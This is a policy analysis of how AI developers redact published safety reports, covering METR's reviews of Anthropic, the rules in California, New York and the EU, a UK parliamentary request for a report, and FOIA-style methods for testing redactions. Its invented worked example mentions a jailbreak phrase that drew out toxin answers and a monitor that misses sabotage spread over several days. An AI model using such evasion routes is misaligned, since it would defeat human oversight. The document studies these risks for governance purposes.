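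The OpenAI case shows that a company can influence a report in ways a redaction statement wouldn't capture. When reviewers change a report's emphasis or tone after the company comments, nothing is blacked out. The changes may have been improvements, since people who run a system can often correct misunderstandings about it. The reviewers also praised their access, which included more than 1,000 logs of the agents' actions. But readers can't compare the final report with the one the reviewers would have written without OpenAI's comments.

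### One reviewer and mostly one company

Nearly all of this evidence comes from METR, so its independence matters. METR relies mainly on donations, and takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it free use of their models, and its research partly depends on this.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

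METR's published findings are the best evidence that it is not captive to Anthropic. A captive reviewer would probably not have written that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, or that its August report was far from adequate. But these criticisms concern Anthropic's arguments. When METR has judged Anthropic's redactions, it has mostly accepted them, objecting to a label or asking for a summary. The redactions may have been reasonable, or METR may prefer to use its limited influence on the size of the risk, because disputing a redaction could jeopardize its access to the next report. A second reviewer who had the same text and did not need future access could help show which explanation is right.

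METR's expertise also limits what it can confirm. Its staff study what AI agents can do and whether developers can control them, so they can judge well whether a training detail would help a competitor. Judging whether a passage would help someone make a pathogen requires a biologist. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. But METR's reviews contain very little about biological hazard claims, which sound the most alarming and are the hardest for the public to question.

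Reviewers also need a developer's permission to see its unredacted reports. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Later that month, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Testing a model is different from reading a risk report, but both require the company's consent. A developer with something serious to hide could refuse, choose a more lenient reviewer or offer access to a different part of its work, so the documents that reviewers have read are probably not the worst ones.

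The need for a developer's consent also distorts comparisons between developers. Anthropic's mislabelled redaction, miscounted survey answer and softened sentence about the speed of its research are publicly known because it showed METR the evidence needed to find them. METR's list contains no review of another company's risk report. Even if every developer made such mistakes at the same rate, a count of published faults would rank Anthropic worst, and companies that had never shown anyone an unredacted report would appear to have made none.

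## What the law lets developers redact, and who can see the original

METR could read Anthropic's documents only because Anthropic agreed, but a law can require a developer to show them to someone it did not choose. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents and allow redactions, but neither state has a routine way to read the redacted text. The European Union gives its regulator the full text but entitles the public to see much less.

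### California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, these large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

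A developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must keep the removed text for five years.

These grounds fit some of the four invented sentences in the first section better than others. The recipe for training the biology filter could be a trade secret. No ground covers the admission that the developer probably broke its promises to two customers, because fear of a lawsuit is not a legal duty to keep quiet. The developer could redact the eleven-day outage only if publishing it would endanger security or the public. If the rule about a second engineer was part of the published framework, dropping it could be a material change, which the developer would have to publish and justify within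 30 days.

SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can often omit an awkward detail instead of redacting it, which leaves no redaction to justify. The redaction rules also apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR's November assessment was not one of them, so SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify what it removed.

SB 53 does not list the acceleration of AI progress as a separate ground for redaction. A developer worried about speeding up its rivals would have to call the information a trade secret, argue that faster progress threatens public safety, or do both. This could help readers tell commercial reasons from safety reasons, but not if the developer cites both every time.

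### Challenging a redaction in California

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is too little to deter the $5 million concealment in the earlier example. A developer can be liable for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a court might treat a report with 20 unjustified redactions as one violation.

SB 53 does not require developers to send the unredacted original to anyone. The Attorney General could try to obtain it with a subpoena or during a lawsuit, which is probably the main use of the rule that developers keep it for five years. But the office would first need a reason to suspect a particular redaction, and the only information the public version gives about what is missing is the developer's description.

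The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A developer has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. An engineer who sincerely exaggerates a danger may have acted in good faith but not reasonably, while managers who use a plausible danger to hide a bad result have not acted in good faith. The ban could therefore apply to both careless over-redaction and pretext. However, it is uncertain whether labelling a redaction "public safety" counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

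Employees are the people most likely to expose a pretext. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report their employer to the Attorney General or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the transparency rules. The developer can't use a contract to silence them. Unlike most outside reviewers, these employees may have read the original and heard colleagues discuss why to redact it. An editor or lawyer who made the redactions might not qualify, although an older California law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking.

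Some documents go to the state but not to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. These summaries, along with reports of serious incidents and reports from whistleblowers, are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, combined account each year of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise a trade secret.

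The legislature justified the exemption only by saying that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets in that explanation, though the exemption also protects those of developers. Other parts of the law protect trade secrets by name, so the omission doesn't mean that legislators were disguising a commercial motive.

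As amended in July 2025, the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The auditor would have had access to the original and a reason to read it without first suspecting a violation, but would not necessarily have checked each redaction.

### New York's two versions

New York adopted a stronger rule on access, then dropped it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed amendments replacing its contents on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

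The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), let developers redact their published safety protocol to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to keep information confidential as the law required. But if the Attorney General or the state's homeland security division asked for the protocol, the developer could withhold only what federal law required it to withhold, so it could not have refused the state by claiming a hazard or a trade secret. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, where reasonably possible.

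The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has no such right of access and no duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. Its redaction rule is almost identical to California's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended text does help readers by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions, which the first version did not. But the state has lost its easiest way to check whether those justifications are true.

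Hochul's stated objection to the first version was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That does not explain well why the amendments removed the right of access, which specified who could ask, what they could ask for and what a developer could hold back. A better explanation is that the amendments also brought the act into line with SB 53, since California has no such right. Matching rules save developers from having to prepare different public documents for each state, though showing an official the original on request would not have required different public documents.

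The lost right was also limited to the safety protocol, which is a developer's general policy, and did not cover the results of particular tests or a risk report. If a developer had redacted an embarrassing test result from a risk report, the state could not have used this clause to read it.

New York may recover some access through regulation. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting rules, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. The act doesn't specify whether these would be the unredacted versions, and the public versions would add nothing to what developers already post on their websites.

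### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must keep technical documents on these models and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand further information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. A developer can't refuse a request simply because the information includes a trade secret, but officials must keep such secrets confidential and ask only for what they need.

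Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 agree to give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks, and a report on each model with only the redactions that national security laws require. They agree to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries, along with anything that would undermine their safeguards, and the code does not require them to mark or explain each removal. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

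The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying incomplete or misleading information. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

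| | California, SB 53 | New York, as first signed | New York, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, legal duties | Same as California | In public summaries: protecting safeguards and commercial information |
| Notice to readers | Description and justification, as far as the reason permits | None required | Same as California | None required |
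| Who holds the original | Developer, for five years | Developer, until five years after the model is withdrawn; two state offices could ask for it | Developer, for five years | Developer; also the AI Office if the developer signed the code |
| Who can contest | Attorney General, by suing | Attorney General, by suing | Attorney General, by suing | Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

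The EU's system is better at catching a false reason for a redaction, because an official can compare the reason with the original text without waiting for a whistleblower. But the public has to trust that the official did so. Confidentiality makes developers willing to hand over a full report, but it also limits what the Commission can reveal about a misleading summary. In California, readers at least learn that something is missing and the developer's stated reason for removing it.

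### Federal law

In mid-September 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically governing what AI developers must disclose (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters). Congress was considering several bills, including one that would require companies to report AI attempts to evade human oversight. A company that found alarming behaviour during testing might have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody had yet been harmed.

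General laws cover parts of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which could include concealing a known weakness while telling customers that a product is safe. Publicly traded companies, which have included Anthropic since it listed in November, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But the public may need information that investors don't. A failed biology test might be frightening without affecting profits, and a company could honestly decide that investors did not need to know about it.

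Ruberry reported in September that the Trump administration had declined to publish its security framework for AI, and that prominent groups on the left and right had asked for its release. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the framework gives officials better access to developers' documents than the state laws do.

### The Lawfare criticism

Two weeks before SB 53 became law, the legal scholar Hattingh criticised it and bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois in a Lawfare article, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025). All four allowed developers to redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, which Hattingh thought could fail in two ways.

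A developer might redact a genuine trade secret that the public needs in order to understand a danger. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could copy once it learned the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

A developer might also use a trade secret claim, rather than a safety claim, as a pretext for redacting a passage that arguably qualifies. The definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover research ideas, business plans and knowledge of what does not work. Courts often decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and the bills had no procedure for verifying or contesting the claim before then.

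The laws enacted in California and New York do not require a developer to publish a trade secret, however great the public's need for it. Both limit trade-secret redactions to what is "necessary" to protect the secret, but neither requires anyone to weigh the secret's importance against the danger.

Hattingh's point about contesting redactions is also mostly right. The Attorney General can sue over a document that breaks the rules, so a developer's claim is not legally final. But no official has to look at the redactions, and someone who suspects a false claim has no formal way to ask the state to check it. When Hattingh wrote, New York's bill still had a clause giving two state offices access, which was later removed. California had no such clause, so New York moved further from what Hattingh wanted.

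The Michigan and Illinois bills included an annual outside audit, which Hattingh considered the most promising safeguard in any of the four bills. But Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer, with a whole safety programme to examine, would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret claim. The same doubt applies to the audits that California dropped.

Hattingh proposed two changes. One would ban a trade-secret redaction if the public needs the information to be "reasonably" informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The other would require developers to send their redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge a claim after hearing the developer's side. The developer could suggest another way to tell the public what it needs to know, and would then publish the revised document. Federal rules on hazardous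 chemicals already work similarly, and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

If a state adopted only the first change, a developer that could no longer protect an important secret with a commercial claim would have a new reason to make a hazard claim, because Hattingh would still allow redactions for public safety. A developer that wants to hide how it trains a biology filter, for example, can honestly write "trade secret" today. Under the new rule it might write "public safety" instead, and no one would check that label either. Hattingh's review procedure is written for trade-secret claims, so a state that adopted both changes would be wise to extend it to hazard claims.

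Official review would probably find many unjustified claims. When the EPA checked chemical companies' requests for confidentiality, at least part of the claim failed in 39% of cases. But the EPA has staff who understand chemicals, and an Attorney General's office would need staff who could tell whether a paragraph about a filter would help an attacker. Without them, it would accept whatever the developer's engineers told it.

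### The case for protecting trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to object to wider disclosure. A company that spends $20 million on a better safety test may not do so again if every rival gets the test for free. Rivals that copied the test would make their own models safer, which would benefit everyone else, but whoever paid for the next test would lose out. Mandatory publication could also lead companies to write less down. SB 53 lets developers decide how much detail goes into a framework, so a developer that expected to lose its secrets could write a vaguer one.

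California leaves each unredacted original with its developer, which also has a security benefit. A state office that stored the originals from every major developer would be an attractive target for spies, and its defences might be worse than the developers' own. A state could get much of the same protection by inspecting the originals at developers' offices and taking no copies.

As with hazard claims and acceleration claims, these arguments are much weaker for results, such as a filter's failure rate, than for methods.

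The US Constitution also protects trade secrets, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not freely publish information that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The EPA could publish data submitted after a new law removed that promise, because Monsanto then had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. Massachusetts had not promised secrecy, but the court thought tobacco companies could reasonably expect it because states had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

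Hattingh worries that generous AI laws will create the same expectation, making it harder for states to demand more later. The danger is probably greatest for the confidential reports that California already receives, since the state has exempted them from its public-records law. If the state later published them, developers could make an argument much like Monsanto's. They would have a weaker case against a new rule that applied only to future reports and gave clear warning. They would also have a weaker case against confidential inspection, because a secret keeps most of its commercial value if the official who reads it doesn't disclose it.

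### Parliament asks for METR's report

A British parliamentary committee tried to obtain an unredacted AI report without a disclosure law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on September 30, 2026, and questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta two weeks later. On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic to provide, by December 4, the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

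According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the committee was willing to accept the missing material in another form and also wanted to know the basis for each redaction. Anthropic had received the full report on October 22, two weeks before METR published the redacted version, so it had presumably already considered its reasons for removing each passage.

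Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on the day of the deadline to give the committee the full report or the missing parts. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, justified the refusal by describing the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" and saying it could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this explanation for the redactions as a whole and did not explain each one separately.

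The letter is more candid than the acceleration claim METR had quoted in its report, because White put the commercial reason first. White did not make the ordinary hazard claim, that the material would help terrorists or hackers, so the refusal rests only on the commercial and acceleration claims.

White conceded that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which offers some reassurance that METR did not misread the evidence. But both organisations could have made the same mistake, and METR thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

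White also pointed to Amodei's call in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and to his new essay proposing a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. That proposal is in tension with the refusal, because officials can't enforce a speed limit without measuring speed, and METR's redacted evidence is about how fast Anthropic's research is moving and what might slow it down. If Parliament or Congress adopted the proposal, Anthropic would presumably have to show somebody in government the kind of evidence it was withholding from MPs.

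Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

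That criticism is a little unfair, because an acceleration claim can be a sincere safety reason. But Byrne's summary showed the claim's weakness. He described the material as information that could accelerate other developers "if disclosed publicly", a condition White had not included. Both the commercial harm and the acceleration depend on a rival getting the information, and the committee doesn't build AI models.

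### What the committee can do

The committee's formal powers are hard to enforce. Like most Commons select committees, it can send for "persons, papers and records". Byrne's letters were requests, but the committee could follow them with a formal order. If someone in Britain disobeyed, it could report the matter to the House of Commons, which can declare a person in contempt of Parliament. The House has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019, MPs found Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, in contempt for refusing to appear before a committee, but his only punishment was a formal admonishment.

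Anthropic is also an American company, and a British committee has no practical way to get papers from California. It could summon White, who works for Anthropic in the UK, but White may not have the unredacted report. A US congressional committee could subpoena the company and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

A Commons committee can still obtain papers that are within its reach. In 2018 another committee was investigating Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had declined to appear. It learned that Ted Kramer, the founder of an app company suing Facebook, was visiting London with some of Facebook's internal documents. An officer of the House took an order to Kramer's hotel, and Kramer handed the documents over. The committee published many of them within weeks, even though a court in California had sealed them.

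This history gives Anthropic a respectable reason for caution. Parliamentary privilege protects MPs from being sued for what they say in Parliament, so a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against them as it could against METR. Committees often receive evidence in private and usually keep it private. But if this committee later decided that the public needed to know something in METR's report, Anthropic could do little to prevent its disclosure.

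### Why a confidential reader is different

Publishing a passage gives it to every rival at once, while showing it to a few people only risks one of them passing it on. Suppose 11 MPs and four staff read the report, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or about 14%. If only Byrne and one technical adviser read it, the chance falls to about 2%. Anthropic might reasonably think even 2% is too high for its most valuable secrets, but that argument differs from the one for keeping them off METR's website.

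A few more careful readers would add little to the risk, because Anthropic has already let METR's staff study the evidence and at least 200 employees get its unredacted risk reports under its policy. But an employee who leaks can lose a job and shares, while an MP might win praise for informing the public.

Anthropic could raise objections that White's letter did not. Other countries' legislatures would probably ask for the same access, including some that Anthropic trusts less than the House of Commons. As a newly listed company, it would also have to worry about readers learning something that could move its share price. And MPs might not understand the evidence well enough to judge it.

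The committee could address several of these objections by asking the UK's AI Security Institute to read the missing text instead and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. The institute has technical staff and experience of handling developers' secrets. White praised Anthropic's work with the institute in the letter, though the company had declined to submit its latest model for testing in September. The institute's report would give MPs a second opinion from people Anthropic had not selected, although the public would still be unable to check the evidence.

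Refusing a confidential reader is therefore more suspicious than refusing to publish, but it does not prove that the stated reason is a pretext. A developer with an embarrassing secret would refuse, and so would one that sincerely believed politicians can't keep secrets. Their explanations would distinguish them, because an honest developer should be able to identify which passages are too sensitive for any reader and offer to show the rest under conditions it accepts. White's letter made no such offer, but the request it answered, as Faisal described it, did not promise confidentiality. Byrne's second letter does promise it, so a reply that again mentions only rivals would not explain why the committee can't read the report in private.

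## How a reviewer can test a redaction

A committee, regulator or hired expert with access to the original still has to decide whether each redaction is justified. American courts have faced this problem since the 1970s, because the Freedom of Information Act lets people request a federal agency's records and sue if it refuses. AI reviewers can use the courts' procedures, though judges have often applied them timidly.

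### How courts check secrecy claims

In a lawsuit over withheld government records, only one side, the agency, can read them. A federal appeals court partly remedied this in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (D.C. Circuit, 1973). Agencies now commonly give the court and the requester an itemised list of what they have withheld, called a *Vaughn index*. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the index must match each withheld passage to a legal exemption and to the agency's reasons for using it. The agency must prove that the withholding is lawful, and the judge must decide the matter afresh instead of asking only whether the agency acted reasonably.

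An index is useful only if it gives enough detail for a reviewer to dispute it. The Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*, a digest of rulings, describes a 2012 case in which a judge sent back the Federal Communications Commission's index because it relied on "conclusory assertions". Courts let agencies sort passages into coded categories and explain each category once, but they have rejected categories that were too broad, and "public safety" would be a very broad one.

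The Act, as quoted by the Department of Justice, also requires agencies to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record. In *Mead Data Central, Inc. v. United States Department of the Air Force* (1977), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency claiming nothing is separable must describe the documents well enough to justify that claim. Under this rule, the Air Force in *Reynolds* would have had to explain why it couldn't publish the crew's mistakes without also revealing details of the secret mission.

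If the index leaves doubts, the judge can read the documents in private. In a 2012 case summarised by the Department of Justice, a judge did this with Treasury papers and found that some of the text could be released because it explained a decision the Treasury had already made. When there are too many documents to read, courts accept samples, such as every hundredth document out of about 20,000. In the case with that sample, the appeals court called an error rate of 25% "unacceptably high".

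*Defense and Deference* (Perlin 2020) gives an example of what an index can miss. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Seven years into the case, a court-appointed expert examined a sample of the 2,000 disputed documents. The department then agreed to look again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news story. Neither its index nor its sworn statements had mentioned that it was withholding a news story, so a judge who relied on them would not have known.

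### How often judges defer

Judges rarely overrule agencies that withhold records. The legal scholar Paul Verkuil expected courts that review an agency's decision afresh to side with the agency 40% to 50% of the time, but they did so in 90% of Freedom of Information cases. Susan Nevelow Mart and Tom Ginsburg studied 163 rulings on classified records by trial judges in Washington between 1974 and 2012, and found that requesters won anything in only six.

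These figures don't prove that judges defer too much, because agencies may usually be right. Perlin therefore checked whether the quality of the government's explanation made a difference. She graded the explanations in 106 rulings on classified records before looking at the outcomes.

| Quality of the explanation | Rulings | Government won |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly inadequate | 21 | 76% |
| Ambiguous, weaker | 26 | 69% |
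| Ambiguous, stronger | 18 | 83% |
| Clearly adequate | 41 | 85% |

Perlin found no statistically significant link between quality and outcome. There may still be a small one, since 106 rulings are too few to exclude it, and another grader might have sorted some explanations differently. The most worrying result is in the first row, where judges accepted the explanation they had in 16 of 21 cases, though they could have asked for a better one in all 21.

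Courts presume that agencies act in good faith, and judges often say they lack the expertise to second-guess claims about national security. A reviewer of AI disclosures need not presume good faith and can have the relevant expertise. But an itemised list of reasons for redactions will achieve little if the reviewer is as reluctant as most judges to reject a bad reason.

### Seven questions

A reviewer reports on Anthropic's four criteria and can use the following questions to reach the verdicts. Most of the questions require the original text, but readers who have only the published versions can try the last three.

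A reviewer can ask who could do what harm with the redacted passage. A good answer names a type of attacker, the step the passage would help with, and how much it adds to what that attacker can already find. Perlin gave low grades to statements that a document "contained intelligence sources and methods". She gave high grades to specific ones, for example that revealing a prisoner's planned transfer would endanger the prisoner and harm relations with the receiving country. By that standard, "This could assist malicious actors" would get a low grade. But a detailed answer may show only that an engineer is imaginative, and a reviewer who can't think of an attack may not know enough. Perlin recommends making the government report a probability with its claims. The same rule would keep a developer from implying that harm is certain when it puts the chance at 1%.

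*Is it already public?* The reviewer should search research papers, rivals' reports and the developer's own statements. This is the easiest question to answer, and the European Medicines Agency rejected many drug companies' claims because the information was already public. But officially confirming a rumour can still reveal something. Perlin describes how the CIA refused even to confirm that it had records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, after newspapers had reported the agency's role at length. A court accepted the refusal. Similarly, if a developer confirms one of ten rumoured weaknesses, an attacker doesn't need to try the other nine.

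The reviewer should check whether the stated ground for a redaction fits each redacted sentence, because a ground that fits one sentence may not fit the rest of the paragraph. Text redacted on the wrong ground may still be unsafe to publish, so the reviewer should ask for the correct ground before asking for publication.

A reviewer can ask whether a range or a paraphrase could replace the redaction. A range such as "between 10% and 20%" often gives the public what it needs without revealing the exact figure to an attacker or a rival. But readers can sometimes work out the figure from other numbers in the report. If it gives the total failures of two filters and the exact number for one, they can subtract to get the other. A paraphrase can be true but misleading, like Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, so the reviewer should compare it with the original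 before accepting it.

*Did the developer publish similar information when it was flattering?* If last year's report gave a monitor's failure rate as 2% and this year's redacts it, readers will suspect the rate has risen. They may be right, but a higher failure rate is also more useful to an attacker, so the developer may have had a better reason for secrecy this year.

*Did the stated reason change when someone challenged it?* The Air Force changed its reason for withholding in *Reynolds*, but US courts are slow to infer bad faith from a change of position. One court warned that trusting an agency less because it had released more would discourage agencies from reconsidering. So if a developer withdraws part of its claim and publishes the text, a reviewer can treat that as correcting a mistake. A developer that keeps withholding the same text for a new reason may be looking for an excuse,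 though it may also have had two good reasons and mentioned only one.

*When does the need for secrecy end?* A developer can often name an event that would end it, such as the repair of a flaw or the publication of the same method by someone else. Some material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, may never be safe to publish, so a missing date isn't always suspicious. A reviewer also can't always rely on a date, since the developer can choose a distant one or keep extending it. If a passage later becomes safe to release, that doesn't show that withholding it earlier was wrong, as the D.C. Circuit has pointed out about government records.

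### Comparing good and bad results

If a report contains enough results, a reviewer can compare how often the developer redacts unfavourable and favourable ones. Suppose a report has 30 unfavourable test results and 70 favourable ones, and the developer redacts 12 of the unfavourable results and 7 of the favourable ones. The redaction rates are 40% and 10%, so the developer is four times as likely to redact an unfavourable result.

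Even an honest developer would redact bad news more often than good news, because evidence of a dangerous capability can be both unfavourable and hazardous. For example, a result showing that a model can help someone design a toxin is unfavourable, and its details may also be dangerous to publish. To test for pretext, a reviewer therefore needs to compare redaction rates for favourable and unfavourable results of similar hazard. The two developers in the table have the same overall redaction rates for different reasons.

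| | Unfavourable results redacted | Favourable results redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, high hazard | 12 of 24 (50%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Developer A, low hazard | 0 of 6 (0%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| Developer B, high hazard | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Developer B, low hazard | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| Either developer, all results | 12 of 30 (40%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |

Developer A redacts half of its high-hazard results and none of its low-hazard ones, whether the news is good or bad. It redacts a larger share of its bad news overall only because most of its bad news is high-hazard and most of its good news is low-hazard. Developer B also treats good and bad news evenly among its high-hazard results, but among the low-hazard ones it redacts bad news about ten times as often as good news. This is unlikely to be chance, because if B had picked its nine low-hazard redactions at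 random, seven or more would have been unfavourable only about once in 1,600 tries.

Even B's figures don't prove pretext. The "low hazard" group may be too broad, so that its unfavourable results are more dangerous than its favourable ones. Some of the unfavourable results may contain trade secrets. Staff may also read bad results more carefully before publication and find more to worry about. But the reviewer now knows which seven redactions to investigate, and can ask for the related emails and drafts.

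The person who grades the hazards should not know which results the developer redacted, just as Perlin graded explanations before looking at the rulings. The reviewer should also take the list of results from the developer's test logs, so that the list includes any results the report omits. The check needs many redactions, so it would have been almost useless for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five.

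### A worked example

An invented developer publishes a risk report with five redactions. A reviewer reads the original and finds the text below.

| | Label | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public safety | The opening phrase that made the model answer 31 of 40 questions about toxins correctly, together with that score |
| 2 | Public safety | "Two of our five safety reviewers advised us to delay the release." |
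| 3 | Trade secret | The recipe for the data used to train the monitor that watches the company's AI agents |
| 4 | Public safety | "The monitor misses 18% of sabotage attempts if the agent spreads them over several days." |
| 5 | Could accelerate other developers | "AI tools have cut a standard training experiment from nine days to four." |

The first redaction covers too much. The developer should withhold the phrase until the weakness is fixed and retested, because it gives an attacker a working method. The score doesn't reveal a method, though it might encourage attackers by showing that the model is worth the effort. The developer could instead report "more than half", which would give the public most of the information it needs.

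Nobody could use the second sentence to hurt anyone. The developer's previous report announced that all five reviewers had supported the release, so it was willing to publish this information when it was flattering. When the reviewer objects, the developer says the real reason is personal privacy, although the sentence names nobody. The hazard claim is false, and this redaction is the most likely of the five to be a pretext. But an editor might have put the same label on every redaction in the chapter without thinking, so the reviewer should ask who chose the label and what they wrote at the time.

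The third redaction is justified. The recipe cost money to develop, a rival could copy it, and the label is accurate. The developer can tell readers that it trained the monitor on artificial examples of sabotage, and can agree to reconsider the redaction in a year or when someone else publishes a similar recipe.

The fourth is the hardest. The phrase "over several days" could help a dishonest employee, or a future model that learned from the published report, evade the monitor. The failure rate would help them much less, but it matters a great deal to the public because the previous report gave a rate of 4%. The developer could write that the monitor misses nearly a fifth of attempts in the worst conditions it tested. Before accusing the developer of hiding a decline, the reviewer should check what the 4% measured. If it was an average over all conditions, the monitor may not have become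 worse.

The fifth sentence describes a result, not a method, and the chief executive has already told a conference that experiments now run twice as fast. The exact figures might still help a rival compare its progress. Replacing them with "roughly halved" would avoid that problem while confirming what the chief executive said.

One of the five redactions is therefore justified, three should be narrowed and one should be removed. The reviewer should report both that 80% of the redactions failed at least in part and that only 20% were wholly unjustified, because a reader who saw only the first figure might think the developer had no good reason to hide most of the text.

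### A signed justification

A developer could answer several of these questions before it redacts anything. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a procedure for this in July. Keivan Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, warned that without one, an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". Under the proposal, a review committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

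1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the harm is, and how large it would be.
3. Whether redacting details, combining figures or limiting access would reduce the danger.
4. Which level of disclosure applies: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, or delayed release.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

An incomplete request would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would include the head of the study, a safety reviewer with no connection to it and at least one outside expert. A public log would list the categories of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the restriction and the names of the people who signed. Anyone could object that a restriction was too broad, that it had outlasted its date or that the committee was not independent enough. A new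 committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then rule on the objection.

Navaie wrote these rules for research papers, but the strictest version covers claims that a developer uses to justify releasing a model, and many risk reports make such claims. This version requires a standing committee that keeps minutes. The minutes could be valuable evidence of motive because they would record the committee's reasons before anyone had challenged them.

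However, the form has a serious gap because it has no questions about what the developer would gain commercially from secrecy, or whether it has published similar information when the news was good. A committee could complete all five parts honestly for a passage that the developer mainly wanted to hide from customers. Adding those two questions would make the form a better test for pretext.

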